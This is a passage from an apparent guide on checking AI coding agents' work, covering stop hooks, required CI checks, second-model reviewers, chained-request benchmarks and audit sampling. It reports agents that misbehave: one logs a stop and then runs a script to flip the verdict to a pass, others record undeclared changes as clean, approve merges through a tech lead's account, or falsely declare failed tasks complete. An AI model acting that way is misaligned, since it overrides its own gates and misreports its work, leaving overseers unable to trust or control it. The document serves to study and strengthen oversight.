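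Claude therefore no longer judges whether the work is finished, but it still chooses and produces the evidence. If it runs 30 of the 1,200 tests and the condition is "the tests pass", the evaluator may accept that. Anthropic recommends that the condition name the check, such as `npm test` exiting with code 0, and anything that must not change. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short practitioner guide, overstates what a goal does when it claims that one ensures an unattended run finishes correctly. An evaluator that can't open files can't detect that a test file has lost half its tests, for example, unless the change appears in the conversation.

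A goal can also run for a long time, so Anthropic advises users to set a limit in the condition, such as stopping after five tries. But the evaluator also relies on the conversation to judge whether that limit has been reached, so it is less reliable than a counter in a script.

### Required status checks on a code host

A code host such as GitHub can enforce checks after the session, when someone tries to merge the agent's change into the main code. The team marks certain CI results as required. The agent can still stop at any time, but GitHub blocks the merge until those results pass, so a missing result blocks it too.

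Required checks also prevent one kind of stale evidence from counting. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a result counts only if it is for the latest commit, the most recent saved version of the change. If the invoice agent tidies the date handling after a successful run, GitHub requires a new run.

The same rules count success, neutral and skipped results as successful, so if a configuration error causes the permission tests to be skipped, the merge can go ahead. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* describes how the company dropped a plan to report skipped jobs as successes. CircleCI chose to report nothing for them, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it. A team can get the same protection with one final required job that fails unless every other job ran.

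Whether a required check can be enforced depends on the agent's permissions as well as the rule. An August 2021 version of GitHub's *About branch protection rules* warned that anyone with write access to a repository could set the result of any check. GitHub may have tightened this since, but an agent working under a developer's account can often do whatever that developer can. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under that rule, the only approval came from an agent using the tech lead's account.

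### When the agent keeps its own gate

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow in which the agent was responsible for nearly all the enforcement. They designed it for Claude Code and used it on nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, Python programs and books. A main agent gave each task to a helper agent, along with a list of files the helper could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory. If it found a change that no task had declared, its instructions were to record the change and stop.

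The logs contain 247 of these checks. The main agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped because of the check in four. In one of the others, it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained. The agent carried on and checked the next block four minutes later. Elsewhere, it recorded undeclared changes as clean or took a new inventory that included them.

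Most of the flagged changes were harmless. Six of the 11 came from a program that synchronized the folder with cloud storage, and others came from requests the researchers had made during the work. The agent often had a sensible reason to continue, but the rule left that decision to people, and the agent kept making it itself. Warnings from a separate reviewer in the workflow didn't stop the agent either. When the reviewer reported that nobody had approved four new tasks, the main agent edited the tasks and started work within two minutes.

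The helpers stayed mostly within their lists and left only one undeclared change in the project folder, which the check caught. Abdo and Brom had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the lists or the checks were responsible. They also relied on Claude Code to analyze logs it had written. The only control that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation was Claude Code's restriction of the reviewer to read-only tools. Abdo and Brom suggest having software compare the files and impose stops that the agent can't rewrite, but they haven't tested this.

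*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes making this the general rule for agents. A separate component judges the work, and ordinary program code enforces the verdict, so the agent can't ignore a rejection. Each check covers one level of the work, such as a single step or the final answer, so a rejection shows what to redo. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent stops and reports which level failed.

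Their pilot used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions that require combining four facts. Without the checks, the model answered none in ten attempts and kept searching until it hit a limit. With simple fixed checks, such as whether an answer exists and has the right type, it answered eight and declined two. The ten attempts were two identical passes over five questions, so the result is effectively four out of five. The version with checks also blocked repeated identical searches, which alone might have kept the model from searching until the limit. The pilot is therefore weak evidence for binding verdicts, but its distinction between an answer and a stated failure is useful. If the invoice agent can't make the permission test pass after three attempts, it is much better for it to report "stopped, permission test still failing" than to weaken the test.

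### Signs that a gate has failed

An agent can treat a request for checks as a formality. After reminders in the user role, the agents in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues ran some command within two turns 90 to 97% of the time, but a recognizable check only 58 to 72% of the time. Even a real check can test the wrong thing. When DeepSeek V4-Flash was asked to make a database query faster, it responded to a reminder by confirming that the output was unchanged, but missed the speed requirement. The sign to look for is a transcript in which the agent becomes more confident after the gate without adding new evidence to the table of requirements.

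In a repair loop, the same check keeps failing for the same reason while the agent edits different files. Sometimes no repair could succeed. In one version of Afoud and Wu's system, a model reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five because they did not guarantee what a future search would return, which no plan can do. A limit on attempts needs to be enforced in code. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops exceeded limits that were set only in the prompt, including one that ran for 67 rounds against a limit of 30. When a loop reaches its limit, the system should hand the work to a person and name the failing check, and it should never count the check as passed.

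Stale results are easiest to spot by comparing the last edit with the last test output. A stop hook tests the files as they are when the agent stops, but a goal's evaluator may read output from before the latest edit. Checks can also alter the work they are checking, as Kimi's sample content did. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for a test, which removed a component the finished system needed. Running the final checks on a copy avoids this.

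Finally, a gate can work as intended but test only what is easy to test. In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, one chain of searches was meant to identify an Italian navigator who explored for England, but wrongly ended at James Cook. Every check passed because each intermediate answer had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. The invoice gate would have the same weakness if it ran the formatter and the old tests but didn't test permissions. A gate may have this problem if it fails only on formatting while reviewers keep finding substantive errors.

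New fixed checks can catch some of those errors. In the same pilot, the agent once submitted a placeholder, an ellipsis, as its answer. It passed all seven fixed checks on answers, but the reviewing model caught it. Afoud and Wu then wrote a fixed check for placeholders in three lines of code, and recommend doing the same for every error a reviewer catches repeatedly.

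## Giving the checking to a second model

A second model can catch errors that no fixed check covers, such as the placeholder answer in Afoud and Wu's pilot. It can do three jobs, which need different information and fail in different ways.

| Job | What the second model needs | In the invoice example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the checks | The original request, the names and inputs the code must use, the existing tests | Write the test in which two users export the same month | It misreads the request the way the author did |
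| Run the checks | The exact commands and a fresh copy of the submitted version | Run all the required tests and pass on the full output | It runs the wrong command or reads only part of the output |
| Judge the finished work | The request, the final code, the raw test output, and preferably a way to run the program | Decide whether users can export only their own invoices | It accepts plausible code or objects to correct code |

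Ordinary software is usually better than a model at running checks. A model is worth using when a check, such as clicking through a web page, takes some judgment.

The reviewer can do all of these jobs without the author's summary, which is a poor place to start. It leaves out whatever the author never considered and, like many of the reports in OverclaimBench, may claim more than the author checked. If the invoice agent writes that users can export only their own invoices, a reviewer who starts from that summary may find code that filters invoices by company and agree. A reviewer who starts from the request has to work out which invoices a user should be able to export. The summary is more useful afterwards, as a list of claims to test.

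Hiding the author's account of its work from the reviewer has a small measured benefit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) collected 900 reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, was 28.6% when it reviewed them in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written them. That difference could be due to chance, and only the same-session reviewer had the original request. The case for withholding the summary therefore depends more on what summaries omit than on this experiment.

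### How well models judge finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested the third job. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models from their chains of requests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing who had written them. For each review, the model had a fresh container, where it could write and run tests, and up to 60 model calls before it accepted, rejected or abstained.

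The reviewers were right about 53% of the time. Half of the implementations were wrong, so a coin flip would have been right 50% of the time.

The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient reviewers and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

Cuadron and Gupta combine the two kinds of error in a measure called Youden's J:

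J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1, and a reviewer that accepts everything or flips a coin has a J of 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score. It rejected 23.0% of the wrong implementations and accepted 92.2% of the correct ones, so its J was 0.230 + 0.922 − 1, or 0.15. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong implementations and accepted 41.6% of the correct ones, so its J was 0.01.

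Suppose a team's agent submits 100 pieces of work, of which 80 are right, and these two models review them at the same rates:

| Reviewer | Accepted | Share of accepted work that is right | Rejected | Share of rejected work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89 | 83% | 11 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 80% | 59 | 20% |

Without any review, 80% of the work is right, so the overseer learns almost nothing when either model accepts a piece of work. Rejections from Opus 5.5 are more useful. The work it rejects is wrong about twice as often as the rest, so they are a reasonable way to decide what to inspect first. The work that Astra rejects is no worse than a random sample.

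The strict reviewers were much more lenient with their own work, even though nobody had told them it was theirs. Each GPT model accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of other models'. Each also rejected fewer of its own correct ones. This is probably because a model reviewing its own work finds its earlier reading of the request plausible, whether or not that reading is right.

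Instructions can also make a checking model stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five older models, including GPT-4o, a correct and a buggy version of each of more than 700 short programs. The models judged each version against the program's description without running it. They often rejected correct code, and made more mistakes when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix.

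Jin and Chen suggest running the proposed fix and the original code on the same tests, so that the fix becomes evidence for or against the objection. An overseer can similarly require every objection to include an input that makes the program fail. For the invoice export, that could be a user and a month for which the file contains someone else's invoice.

### Why a fresh judge did better with robots

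A second model did far better in a study of agents that control robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, 30 simulated tasks such as setting up a chain of dominoes. Each agent had to decide for itself when it had finished. Claude Code declared 82.1% of its failed attempts complete, and Codex declared 70.9%.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh session, the instruction, a hint and the last camera images the agent had received, but not the agent's claim of success. The judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. That gives a J of 0.66 for Claude Code's work and 0.80 for Codex's, while the same model scored 0.01 on code.

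The code reviewers did worse even though they ran the code as well as reading it. Their tests exercised the code in 94 to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes no rate by more than two points.

The difference probably has more to do with what the evidence shows. An image of a fallen domino shows the failure itself, but a test exposes an error only if the reviewer picks an input that triggers it and knows the right result. Depending on the model, the code reviewers wrote tests that failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2 to 13% of pairs.

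The choice of cases also made the robot judge look better than it would have over all 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues kept 23. They dropped six because the final image doesn't clearly show the outcome, such as whether the robot played the right tune, and the judge rejected many true completions of these tasks. They dropped another because neither agent had completed it.

The code experiment, by contrast, selected for harder errors. The author of each wrong implementation had submitted it as finished, often after its own tests had passed, and so had already removed many of the easy errors. The robot agents had looked less carefully. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1%. Neither study can separate the effect of visible outcomes from the effect of easier errors.

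An agent can notice evidence of a failure without recognizing that it has failed. In one of its domino attempts, Codex reported that a blue domino had fallen during handling but still declared the task complete. The fresh judge pointed to the same domino and concluded that the chain could no longer reach the bell.

The overseer of the invoice agent should give the reviewer an outcome to inspect as well as the code. The reviewer can find an error just by comparing one user's exported file with a separate list of that user's invoices, whereas finding it from the permission code requires first identifying the case in which the code fails.

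Checks on single actions were much less useful. Bai and colleagues added software that sent Claude Code a message when it failed to grasp or place an object. In 60 attempts without those messages, Claude Code failed 16 times and claimed success in 14 of the failures. With the messages, it again failed 16 times and claimed success in 13 of those failures.

### Errors that models share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers.

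Agreement was higher between models from the same developer. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different developers, so using two of the best models doesn't guarantee two independent checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The 60% figure should not be applied to code review, because code can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

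Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

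As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, which is about 4.8 here. Even a hundred judges with the same correlation would therefore provide less information than five independent ones.

Using a reviewer from another developer does seem to help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a broader 2025 comparison of models that check solutions to problems, found that a model usually gains little from checking its own solutions and that checking by a different family of models often helps more.

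Song compared pairs of reviews on the 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. The reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 individually. If their misses had been independent, the pair should have found about 96, so the two models still overlooked many of the same errors.

The gain from mixing may also have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 145 errors that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because the scoring program matched keywords against a Korean answer key and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that round were in English. Claude's results also varied a lot. It found 56 errors in one round and 37 and 29 in the other two.

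A weak reviewer can do worse than self-review even if it comes from a different developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the study, had an F1 of 24.0%, lower than Claude's when Claude reviewed its own work in the same session.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that review stays unreliable without a fixed reference outside the models. It cites an industrial study in which developers adopted 90.9% more of a reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from human-written specifications. Adoption measures whether developers found the comments useful, which is weaker evidence than a count of errors caught. The argument still applies to the invoices. If two models both take "their own invoices" to mean the company's, a third model may well agree with them, but their output will not match the overseer's written expected result.

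### Separating the builder from the evaluator

Developers have started to assign building and evaluation to separate agents from the outset. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineering report on such a system, built by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs (InfoQ, 2026). One Claude agent expands a short request into a specification, a second builds the program, and a third evaluates it.

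In the first version, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before the builder wrote each part. They settled on 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. The evaluator then clicked through the running program in a browser, tested the server and inspected the database. If the evaluator judged the work to be below the threshold on any grading criterion, such as functionality or code quality, the builder had to fix it.

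Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent on the same one-sentence request. The single agent produced a game whose characters ignored the controls. The three agents produced one that Rajasekaran could play, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one comparison, and the planning agent had also changed the specification, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator was poor at first. It found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and it rarely tried unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

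The GPT reviewers in the code experiment were too skeptical. They rejected more wrong work than the lenient reviewers did, but also far more correct work, and were no better at telling correct work from wrong work. A team tuning an evaluator should therefore test it on work known to be correct as well as on known failures.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into parts and moved the evaluator to the end. On a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. Rajasekaran found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks the newer model could already do reliably.

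These results, and the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured with a separate reviewer, are compatible with the finding that reviewers do barely better than chance, partly because a false alarm does less harm when the agent can respond to it. Cuadron and Gupta counted every rejection of correct code as an error, but in a repair loop the agent may look again, find nothing wrong and resubmit.

Another reason is that any objection makes the agent do more work. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the unchecked "not complete" message helped on SWE-bench about as much as a real reviewer did. A mediocre judge can therefore still improve the agent's work, but its approval is a poor reason to accept that work.

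### Calling a verifier on only some steps

A second model can also intervene while the agent is working, before it takes a bad step. Doing this at every step is expensive, so Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide which steps need it. The system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action, such as a command or an edit.
2. The small model scores the proposal.
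3. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them too, and the agent carries out the best one.

Selectivity matters because checking every step can nearly triple an agent's cost, at the prices Zou and colleagues use to illustrate their cost formula. Of every dollar an agent normally costs, 80 cents pays for reading the session history and 20 cents for writing. Proposing two extra actions at every step adds 32 cents for rereading the history at a discount and 40 cents for writing. Having the agent's own large model compare the proposals adds another $1.20, for a total of $2.92. Doing the same at only 5% of steps adds about 10 cents to the original dollar, or about 4 cents if a small local model does the comparing and its running cost is treated as zero.

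Zou and colleagues tested the system on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent's model | Method | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verification | Steps verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 75.47% | 1.00 | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Its own judgment at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | SWE-Verifier | 77.20% | 1.09 | 3.43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 72.60% | 1.00 | 0% |
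| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Its own judgment at every step | 72.67% | 3.99 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-Verifier | 74.27% | 1.13 | 3.59% |

For MiniMax-M2.7, the system intervened at one or two steps per task and solved about nine more tasks out of 500. Results varied by about a point from run to run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also chose MiniMax's thresholds using 202 of the same tasks. The DeepSeek result is more reliable because they neither trained the verifier on DeepSeek's actions nor tuned the threshold for it. Training mainly made the system cheaper. The same small model without training brought MiniMax to 76.93%, at 1.20 times the original cost.

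This verifier chooses among possible next actions and does not evaluate finished work. It might steer the invoice agent toward running the permission test, but a high score for that step does not indicate whether the test will pass.

In preliminary trials with MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues also compared fixed rules for when to intervene, this time with the large model choosing among five proposals. Comparing proposals only in the agent's closing steps solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost. Comparing them at every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost, and at every fifth step 75.0% at 1.39 times. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences in cost are more reliable than the differences in tasks solved.

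## Deciding when and how often to check from outside

Suppose the invoice agent selects invoices by company instead of by user, and nobody notices. The team then asks for a monthly summary email and later a download for accountants, and the agent builds both on the same selection code. By the time a customer complains, three features show people other users' invoices. If the team had run a check from outside right after the first request, it would have had only one feature to repair.

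Cuadron and Gupta used BOBA-Bench, their benchmark of chained requests, to measure how much harm such errors do. *FeatureArc* had also found that agents did much worse after a failed stage, but BOBA-Bench separates the effect of broken code from that of harder requests.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 projects. Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The agent started each request in a fresh conversation, with no memory of writing the existing code. The next request followed whether or not the code passed the hidden tests.

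When the existing code had passed its hidden tests, the agents completed about 95% of individual requests. They completed only 51% of the chains, where a chain counted as complete if the code passed every hidden test after the twentieth request. Chain completion rates ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Within the chains, the models completed 66 to 84% of requests. That seems to conflict with the 95%, but the grader counted a request as incomplete if any test from an earlier request was still failing. Across all the models' first attempts, the requests divide as follows:

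| Outcome of the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Every test passed | 73.0% |
| Something new failed | 8.6% |
| Nothing new failed, but an earlier failure remained | 18.3% |

Most of the shortfall therefore comes from old errors that nobody had fixed. On code without an earlier failure, something new failed in 6.6% of requests, which is close to the 5% for single requests. The 5% may be slightly too low, because it leaves out the projects where the model never produced a verified starting point (40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model), and those were probably harder.

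When the earlier code had passed its tests, agents completed the next request about as often on their own code as on the developers', so building on their own code did not in itself make them do worse. Their completion rates on their own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 was working on Cleo, a library for writing command-line programs. It added three decorators, labels that a programmer puts on a function, each of which could turn a function into a command on its own. The next request, which the agent handled in a fresh conversation, was to let programmers combine the three. The agent saw that the latest change had introduced the decorators, concluded that it had no earlier behavior to preserve, and redesigned them. All 41 application tests it could see passed, and so did the hidden test for the new request. But two of the decorators no longer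 worked on their own and stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

A check of the new request alone would have accepted that work, along with 38.5% of the first failures in the chains, where every new test passed and only earlier behavior broke. When an agent broke an earlier request, the nearest one affected was a median of three requests back, so an outside check has to cover old requirements as well as the latest ones. The agents ran their own tests before 97% of submissions, but these were little help. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the new request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

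### How unnoticed failures compound

If each request has a 4% chance of an unnoticed failure, it has a 96% chance of succeeding. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty requests succeed is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

| Chance of failure per request | 5 requests all succeed | 10 requests all succeed | 20 requests all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
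| 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

The 44% should be compared with the share of attempts in which every request succeeded at its own step and no passing test ever broke, which was just under 40%. The 51% of chains that the agents completed is not comparable, because it includes chains in which later work repaired an earlier failure.

A constant failure rate predicts that stricter measure well. Cuadron and Gupta took each model's failure rate on requests that followed only successes, which was about 3% for the best model and 6% for the weakest, and compounded it over twenty requests. The prediction was too high for every model, by at most three points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the prediction was 56.8% and the actual figure was 55.7%.

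This fit concerns only the first failure in a chain. The failures are not independent in other respects. Once something in the code is broken, the rate of new failures rises from 6.6% of requests to 15.8%, partly because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. To separate the effect of broken code from that of harder requests, three models also attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code.

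| Model | Next request failed after an unnoticed failure | Same requests failed on correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Building on broken code added 9 to 19 percentage points to the failure rate, although the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. The rate was also higher when the next request did not touch the faulty code. Those samples are small, but they suggest that an error may affect later work elsewhere in the code.

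Failures also cluster in particular projects. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 chains and completed the same 46 others. If the models had failed independently, each group would have had fewer than one chain. When two models failed the same chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, against 5.4% expected by chance. An overseer therefore can't apply the 44% to a particular project, since some projects will nearly always go well and others nearly always fail.

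Most of these errors persist. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, 27% passed again later, usually within one or two requests. An error that lasts longer than that will probably remain until someone outside finds it.

### What an outside verdict recovers

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with one change. If a requested behavior was failing after any of the first 19 requests, the agent received that request again in a fresh conversation, with a message that outside verification had failed but no description of the problem. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request arrived.

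This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but it also increased the share in which a passing test broke at some point.

| Model | Chains completed, without and with the message | Chains in which a passing test broke, without and with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% → 73.9% | 21.1% → 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% → 68.6% | 31.8% → 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% → 46.8% | 43.2% → 47.9% |
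| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% → 44.6% | 41.1% → 50.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 51% → 59% | 35% → 41% |

Completion rose by 1 to 22 points, and the gains for the three GPT models could be due to chance. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. Without them, a chain took a median of 182 to 739 calls, depending on the model.

The extra breakage probably happens because the agent has to repair code it doesn't remember writing. The overseer should therefore rerun all the checks after a repair, including those for earlier requests.

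A related experiment kept each chain in one long conversation. After a successful repair, Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% after an unsuccessful one and 3.8% on code that had been right from the start. The errors that an agent can repair may be milder, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. But a fresh conversation without the message didn't help, which suggests that another look at the code wasn't enough without the verdict.

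Naming the failing tests was much more effective than saying only that something had failed:

| Message to the agent | Failures that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired | Failures that GPT-6.1 Sol repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| "Verification failed", up to four times | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| The same message with the failing tests named, once | 44.5% | 37.1% |

The more specific message also led to more side effects. Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 12.0% of the rounds that named the failing tests and 7.2% of those that didn't. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 12.6% and 4.9%.

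The projects' developers wrote the hidden tests that produced these verdicts, and few overseers have such tests. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running them costs about a tenth of a cent per check in computing, excluding the work of writing and maintaining them. The median check took 16 to 17 seconds. The agent's own work on a whole chain cost an average of $9 to $22, depending on the model. A team should therefore run the automated tests it has after every request and limit only the checks that take a person's time.

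### When the verdict is wrong

An overseer may also reject correct work. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains, each in one long conversation, and rejected correct submissions at random while reporting every real failure.

| Model | No verdicts | Accurate verdicts | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
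| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |

The figures are the shares of chains completed. After a false alarm, the agents nearly always changed something, but the work still passed about 98% of the time, so occasional false alarms did almost no harm. When half of the correct submissions set off a false alarm, the agents spent about a third of their model calls looking for errors that weren't there, and most of the gain disappeared.

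False alarms did more damage when the repair began in a fresh conversation. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 9.5% of the needless repairs. When half were rejected, it completed 67% of the chains, compared with 76% when the verdicts were accurate and 69% when it received no verdicts. The strict GPT reviewers described earlier rejected about half of the correct implementations, so their verdicts would be a poor substitute for hidden tests even if the reviewers caught every error.

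### Auditing a sample of reports

A team that can't have a person inspect every piece of work can audit a random sample. The basic calculation gives the number of audits needed to see at least one bad report.

Let *b* be the share of reports that are bad. A randomly chosen report is fine with probability 1 − *b*, so *n* of them are all fine with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one bad report is therefore

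1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

For that chance to be at least 95%, (1 − *b*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *b*).

Dividing by ln(1 − *b*) reverses the inequality because that logarithm is negative. If 5% of reports are bad, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 audits. If 37% are bad, about the share with an unfaithful claim in Yang and colleagues' sample, the result is 6.5, so 7 audits are enough.

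| Share of reports that are bad | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 37% | 7 |

By the same formula, if the team finds no bad reports in 59 audits, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of reports are bad. With only 20 clean audits, that limit is 14%.

The formula assumes that an audit always recognizes a bad report. If it recognizes only 60% of them, a 5% rate of bad reports looks like 3%, and the team needs 99 audits instead of 59. The formula also assumes a large supply of reports. If there are only 100 and 5 are bad, 45 audits are enough, because each report the team audits and finds clean raises the share of bad ones among the rest.

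Sampling is a good way to find out whether a stream of reports is trustworthy, but it removes few errors. If 50 of 1,000 reports are bad, 59 audits will find about three of them and leave the other 47 in place. The overseer also can't get the same assurance by picking the 59 reports that look easiest to audit, since bad reports may be more common among the others.

### Whether audits deter skipped checks

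The sampling formula treats the share of bad reports as fixed, but the inspected party may respond to the inspections. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and an opponent who may tamper with what the inspector samples. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic result with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers caught without a ticket pay a fine, so if inspectors check a share *p* of passengers, riding without a ticket costs *p* times the fine on average. A passenger who cares only about money should buy a ticket once that average exceeds the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, this happens when inspectors check more than one passenger in 20.

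The same condition applies to skipped checks. If skipping a check saves effort worth *S*, someone detects the omission with probability *D*, and detection brings a penalty *P*, skipping stops paying when

*D* × *P* > *S*.

The chance of detecting a skipped check depends on how often the overseer audits and how good the audits are. Suppose skipping a check saves effort worth 1, the penalty is 10, and an audit catches 60% of omissions. To make skipping a net loss for the agent, the overseer has to audit more than one task in six, because at exactly one in six the expected penalty is 1/6 × 0.6 × 10 = 1, which only equals the effort saved.

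False alarms weaken the deterrent because honest work is sometimes penalized. If they occur with probability *F* and bring the same penalty, the condition becomes (*D* − *F*) × *P* > *S*. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible and both sides choose at the same time, consistent compliance is no longer stable. It becomes stable again if the inspector credibly announces a suitable strategy in advance. In Munich, however, inspections were not entirely random, because regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked. An overseer should therefore announce how often audits happen but not which tasks they will cover.

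A limited supply of audits should also last the whole period. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe Dresher's game as one between a customs inspector and a smuggler who learns of each inspection as it happens. Suppose there are two days and one inspection, getting caught costs the smuggler 1, and staying honest costs ½. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3:

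- If the smuggler acts on the first day, the expected loss is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If the smuggler waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector has used up the inspection and the second day is safe. Otherwise the inspector will be there on the second day, so the smuggler stays honest at a cost of ½. The expected loss is 2/3 × ½ = 1/3.

The smuggler therefore gains nothing by choosing one day over the other. An inspector who always came on the first day would leave the second uninspected. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that when the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side complies as long as inspections remain.

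All of this depends on a penalty, because if *P* is zero, no rate of auditing can make *D* × *P* greater than *S*. A deployed model usually bears no penalty after its session ends. Rejecting its work does not change its weights, and the next session normally starts without any memory of the rejection. The overseer can write in the instructions that one task in six will be audited, but the model's response depends on what it learned in training and may not match what the game predicts. In Du's study, Claude worked longer after reading that nobody would review its code.

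The result applies better during training, when a grader can lower the reward for skipping a check and the penalty changes the model. It also applies to people and companies, such as a contractor who submits an agent's work or a vendor who could lose a customer. Within a single session, a rejection means more work for the agent, which may act as a small penalty if effort affects the agent's behavior and the agent has reason to expect the rejection.

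A penalty has to apply to the skipped check or the false report. If it also applies when an agent honestly reports a failing test, it gives the agent less reason to check.

For a deployed agent, an overseer should therefore plan audits around the errors they will catch and treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

### Dividing a fixed checking budget

Suppose the invoice team gives its agent 40 tasks a month and has ten hours for a person to check the work. Automated tests already run on everything, so the error rates below count only errors those tests miss. The numbers are invented, except for one assumption taken from BOBA-Bench.

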